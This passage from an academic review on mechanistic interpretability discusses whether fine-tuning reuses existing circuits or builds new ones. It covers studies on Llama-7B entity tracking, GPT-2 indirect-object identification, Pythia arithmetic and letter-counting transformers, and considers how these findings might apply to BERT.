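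Most tasks require more than one such adjustment. A task that requires $r$ of them needs at least about $r$ trainable weights that affect the outputs in different ways, which would explain why very small subsets fail. Adewuyi and colleagues estimate that about 44 directions account for most of the variation in the gradients on the sorting task. They calculated this from 150 gradients, which cannot span more than 150 directions, so the true number could be higher. They attribute the low number to reinforcement learning, which keeps each update close to the current model. But random subsets also work in supervised fine-tuning, which does not enforce that limit, so the pretrained weights are a more likely common cause.

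The location of the changed weights is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. Training can make the same adjustment by changing different weights, and retraining a region can produce different behavior from grafting weights into it.

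## Tracing circuits before and after fine-tuning

Pruning shows which parts of a fine-tuned model a task needs, but not whether those parts had the same function before fine-tuning. Since 2023, several groups have tested this more directly by finding a mechanism in a language model and looking for it again after fine-tuning. They all used models that generate text, so their results apply to BERT only by analogy.

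### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in whatever decides the answer. They copy one component's activation (its output vector) from the second run into the first, which is called patching, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls. A large fall means that the answer depends on information from that component. Path patching tests a single connection by letting only one later component receive the changed output. The researchers then keep the components that matter most and replace the outputs of the others with averages over many prompts. If the full model's performance is $F(M)$ and the circuit's is $F(C)$, then

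$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with the correct object. Guessing among the seven would be right 14% of the time.

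Prakash and colleagues used path patching and then dropped the heads that contributed little, which left 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Heads at the first mention of the box label gather information about that part of the list. Heads at the label in the final sentence determine the object's position, others carry the position to the last word, and a final group uses it to look up the object. The circuit also includes every feed-forward block, because the search covered only heads.

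They then tested the same 72 heads in three versions of Llama-7B, one fine-tuned on conversations and two on arithmetic. One of the arithmetic models, Goat, was fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Model | Training data | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | No fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
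| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01, so the old circuit still matters after fine-tuning. But its faithfulness in the arithmetic models mostly reflects abilities Llama had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones.

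The same heads could still have taken on a new function, so the researchers also tested what information each group carries. Suppose one prompt asks about the third box in its list and another asks about the first box in a different list. Copying a group's activations from the second run into the first should make the model name the second prompt's object if the group carries the object itself, or the first object in the first prompt if the group carries a position. By this test, each group whose function they could identify did the same job in all four models, and the additional heads in the arithmetic models did the same jobs as the old ones.

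Finally, they copied activations, rather than weights as in grafting, from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the output of the heads that look up the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. This result reveals little about where in the network the improvement began, because these heads pass on the answer itself, and copying a correct answer would help regardless. The heads that carry the position are a better test. Copying their output also raised accuracy substantially, so Llama-7B could already use better position information.

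### Indirect objects in GPT-2

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on the task they were tracing. Like BERT-base, GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers. The task, indirect-object identification, is to complete a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that appears only once, here "Rebecca".

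Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, and others steer attention away from it. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name into the answer. If the name movers fail, backup heads take over, an example of self-repair. Negative name movers lower the correct name's score.

Chhabra and colleagues measured performance as the difference between the scores, or logits, of the correct and incorrect names. It averaged 3.55 in the original model and 26.83 after 100 passes over the training data. They attribute the increase to three changes:

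- Existing heads did their old jobs more strongly.
- New heads joined the circuit and copied the roles of existing ones.
- Some backup heads became ordinary name movers.

The first change was by far the largest. The new heads contributed 1.2 of the circuit's score difference of 6.2 after one pass, but only 0.4 of 26.7 after 100 passes. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they work against the correct answer.

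This is good evidence that fine-tuning can work by strengthening an existing mechanism, but the task hardly required a new one. A score difference of 3.55 already makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the incorrect one, and GPT-2 gets about 98% of such sentences right without fine-tuning. Most of the training therefore raised the probability of answers the model already gave.

In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete the sentence with the repeated name, "Mark". After five passes, the average score difference fell to −11.06. A name-mover head that had promoted "Rebecca" now suppressed it and promoted "Mark". A head can therefore stay in a circuit after fine-tuning even if its effect has reversed, so shared heads are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

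### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that earlier studies had found little change because the base models could already do the tasks. They chose arithmetic problems that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after they fine-tuned all the weights.

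| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 46.9 | 96.8 |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 9.9 | 63.6 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.8 |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0 | 100.0 |

Most of their circuit analysis used LoRA, which reached similar accuracy. Testing every connection by patching would take too long in a model of this size, so they estimated the effect of each one from gradients:

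$$\Delta L(E)\approx\left|(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L(x)\right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the original and altered prompts, $L$ is the loss, and the gradient is averaged over $m=5$ points between the two. The head importance score of Michel and colleagues uses gradients only on the original input. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections.

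They saved the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and calculated an average rate of change for nodes (the components) and for edges (the connections between them):

$$\text{rate of change}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit in the $i$-th of $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, while the lowest layers changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly builds new circuits by reconnecting existing components.

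Part of the difference between the two rates follows from the definitions. A head with ten connections in the circuit can lose nine of them and still count as an unchanged node. Nodes would therefore tend to change less than edges even if the connections changed at random. The measure also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and later returns, and edges near the 5% cutoff may do this repeatedly.

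A further experiment suggests that the edge changes are not just noise. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable LoRA parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On number sequences, this raised accuracy to 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the same number of extra parameters. On addition and subtraction up to 300, the figures were 82.7% and 77.5%. Some of the gain on both tasks may come from the higher learning rates they used in the selected layers.

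On most tasks, the circuits found in Pythia before fine-tuning were more than 80% faithful, even though the model's answers were usually wrong. Faithfulness here measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's, so a circuit can score highly by reproducing the model's mistakes. These circuits therefore don't show that Pythia could already do arithmetic. A faithful circuit in a pretrained model is evidence for the reuse account only if the model can already do at least part of the task.

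### A thin layer over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) controlled what their models could do before fine-tuning. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model that could count a's could therefore get the right answer by counting them and adding one.

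Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the result a wrapper, a small change on top of an intact ability. When the learning rate was one hundredth of the pretraining average, the wrapper was so small that pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged performance on the new task. Simple classifiers could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal vectors.

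Retraining also restored old abilities quickly. Models that had counted both letters in pretraining recovered the original task within 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's took about 4,500 steps to learn the original task, and only at a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues found a similar effect in models that write short children's stories. One method of training a model to avoid plot twists reduced them to 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share rose to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%.

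Fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact:

- At one tenth of the pretraining learning rate, classifiers recovered the number of a's less accurately from models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining.
- In a transformer that Jain and colleagues had programmed by hand to count a's, attention stayed on the a's under most conditions. It changed only when they used the higher learning rate and removed the shortcut from the data.
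- Models with little practice at counting b's learned to count them properly only at the higher rate, and only if the shortcut sometimes failed.

The wrapper result depends partly on the experiment's design, which gave the model an old ability that almost solved the new task. When the shortcut was unreliable and the weights could change more, fine-tuning produced an ability the model had little earlier training in. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse an old ability or construct a new one in the same kind of model, depending on how the model was trained.

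### Circuits compared with random removal

A circuit can persist through fine-tuning because it performs the task or because it contains parts that the model needs for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, indirect-object identification and science questions. They selected the most important 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of those examples.

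They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from removing a random set. The random set had the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks but came from outside the circuit. They defined the circuit's necessity as

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random set}-\text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

They also compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit. The table shows both results for two ways of scoring units: EAP-IG, the gradient method Wang and colleagues used, and RelP, a variant that calculates the gradients differently.

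| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Necessity | Extra damage compared with another task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

A circuit of heads and blocks therefore matters more than a random set, though how much more depends heavily on the method. But removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit.

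These results weaken the case that shared components imply a shared mechanism. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. If unrelated tasks share this much, it is unsurprising to find similar nodes before and after fine-tuning on one task. This concern applies most directly to Wang and colleagues' comparison of nodes, which used the same scoring method. It applies less to Prakash and colleagues, who traced only attention heads and tested what those heads did.

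Addition was partly an exception. Li and Subramani removed only the components that a task's circuit did not share with another task's. This eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic circuits may therefore be more distinctive than most.

### From text generators to BERT

Two of the BERT studies come close to a circuit comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues isolated a core of heads, but only in fine-tuned models. Zhao and Bethard followed a negation head from θ0 through fine-tuning, but they measured only where it attended and did not patch the head to test whether the model used the information.

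Tracing a circuit before and after fine-tuning is harder in BERT than in a text generator. GPT-2 can name the indirect object without fine-tuning because the task only requires predicting the next word. Pretrained BERT has no trained output layer for MNLI, so its performance on MNLI before fine-tuning is not a meaningful baseline. One solution would be to rewrite each MNLI sentence pair as a passage with a blank, which pretrained BERT could fill with a word such as "yes" or "no". Another would be to find the circuit in the fine-tuned model and test whether the same heads carry the same information in pretrained BERT.

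MNLI's varied, natural sentences are also a problem, because circuit studies mostly use simple templates in which changing one or two words changes the answer. HANS would be easier to use because it has examples with the subject and object swapped.

BERT's circuits may also be structured differently from those in a text generator. In a text generator, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model has to produce its answer at the last one. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so information can take many more routes to the classification token.

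The learning rate is a further reason for caution. Jain and colleagues found more disruption of old abilities at a tenth of the average pretraining rate than at a hundredth. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT at a peak rate of 0.0001 and fine-tuned it at 0.00002 to 0.00005, a fifth to a half of that peak. Rates are not strictly comparable between models, and BERT's fine-tuning is short, but researchers do not typically fine-tune BERT at the small rates that left old abilities almost untouched.

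### When rewiring counts as construction

The most useful evidence for deciding between the reuse and construction accounts comes from testing what components do in models whose ability before fine-tuning is known. Llama's position-tracking heads had the same function before and after fine-tuning, as the reuse account predicts, and so did most of the heads in GPT-2's circuit when the model was trained on correct sentences. The letter-counting models that learned to count b's without a reliable shortcut fit the construction account better. In all these cases, the outcome depended roughly on how much of the task the model could already do.

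Wang and colleagues' results are harder to classify. If fine-tuning connects an existing head that reads digits to an existing block that adds them, the parts are reused but the mechanism for addition is new. Even the connection is not entirely new, because the residual stream already carries every component's output to all later layers. An edge enters the circuit when its estimated effect passes a cutoff, so a new edge may have had almost no effect before fine-tuning, or an effect just below the cutoff. Counting new edges does not distinguish between these cases.

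Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give a formula that shows why describing a model as old machinery plus additions does not settle the question. If $f_0$ is the function that a layer computes with pretrained weights and $f_1$ is the function it computes after fine-tuning, then for any input $x$

$$f_1(x)=f_0(x)+\bigl[f_1(x)-f_0(x)\bigr]$$

The computation of any fine-tuned transformer can be written as the sum of a pretrained part and a part that fine-tuning added, even if the new weights have nothing in common with the old. Nuti and colleagues therefore measure the relative size of the two parts, which makes the difference between models one of degree. Relative size doesn't determine function, because a small added part could supply the one step the pretrained model lacked for the task.

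Measuring how much of the improvement the original circuit produces with its fine-tuned weights is more informative. In GPT-2, the original heads accounted for about 98% of the circuit's score difference after 100 passes. In the Llama models trained on arithmetic, they accounted for less than half of the gain in accuracy. The equivalent test for Pythia would be to run the pretrained model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model and see how much of the rise from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences remains.
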